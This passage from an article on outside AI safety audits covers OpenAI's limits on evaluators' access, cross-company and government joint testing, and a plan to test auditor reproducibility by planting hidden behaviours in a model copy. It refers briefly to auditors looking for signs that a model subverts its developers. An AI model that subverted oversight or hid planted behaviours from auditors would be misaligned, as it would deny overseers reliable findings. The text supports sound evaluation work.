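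The amount of access is in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo's head of research said in December that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

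If Apollo finds no sign of subversion and another team does, the difference may come from the material each was allowed to see. Transluce has promised to publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Every assessor should do the same. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a team found less because its access was restricted or because it searched less thoroughly.

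### Tests by rival companies and governments

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models. Anthropic explained, in comments quoted by VentureBeat, that one research team cannot explore all the possible test scenarios. A rival's researchers bring their own methods and have little reason to share the developer's assumptions, so they should be less likely to miss the same problems the developer misses. But because the methods differ, a disagreement between the two companies does not show that either made a mistake.

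Government institutes have run joint tests that are closer to a study of reproducibility. In 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led a trial exercise on one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. When several institutes put set questions to the same model, they can find out whether small differences in procedure change the score, but not whether their staff would look for the same problems if they chose the questions themselves. The American and British institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release that year and published a joint report. Such cooperation can improve a test, but it does not produce two independent conclusions.

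Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has argued that repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. This can make outside assessments more repeatable, because two teams that test the same claim can compare their verdicts directly. Both teams could still miss an unwanted behaviour that no claim covers, so this approach should supplement open-ended audits rather than replace them.

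OpenAI's four assessors could get some evidence of reproducibility while keeping their separate tasks. Each could spend one week auditing the same released model, with the same access and open brief, and submit a sealed list of findings before any discussion. A fifth group could plant a few behaviours in a copy of the model and prepare a clean copy for comparison. Four teams would be too few to measure the variance between auditors well, but their lists would show how much their findings overlapped and how many of the planted behaviours every team missed.
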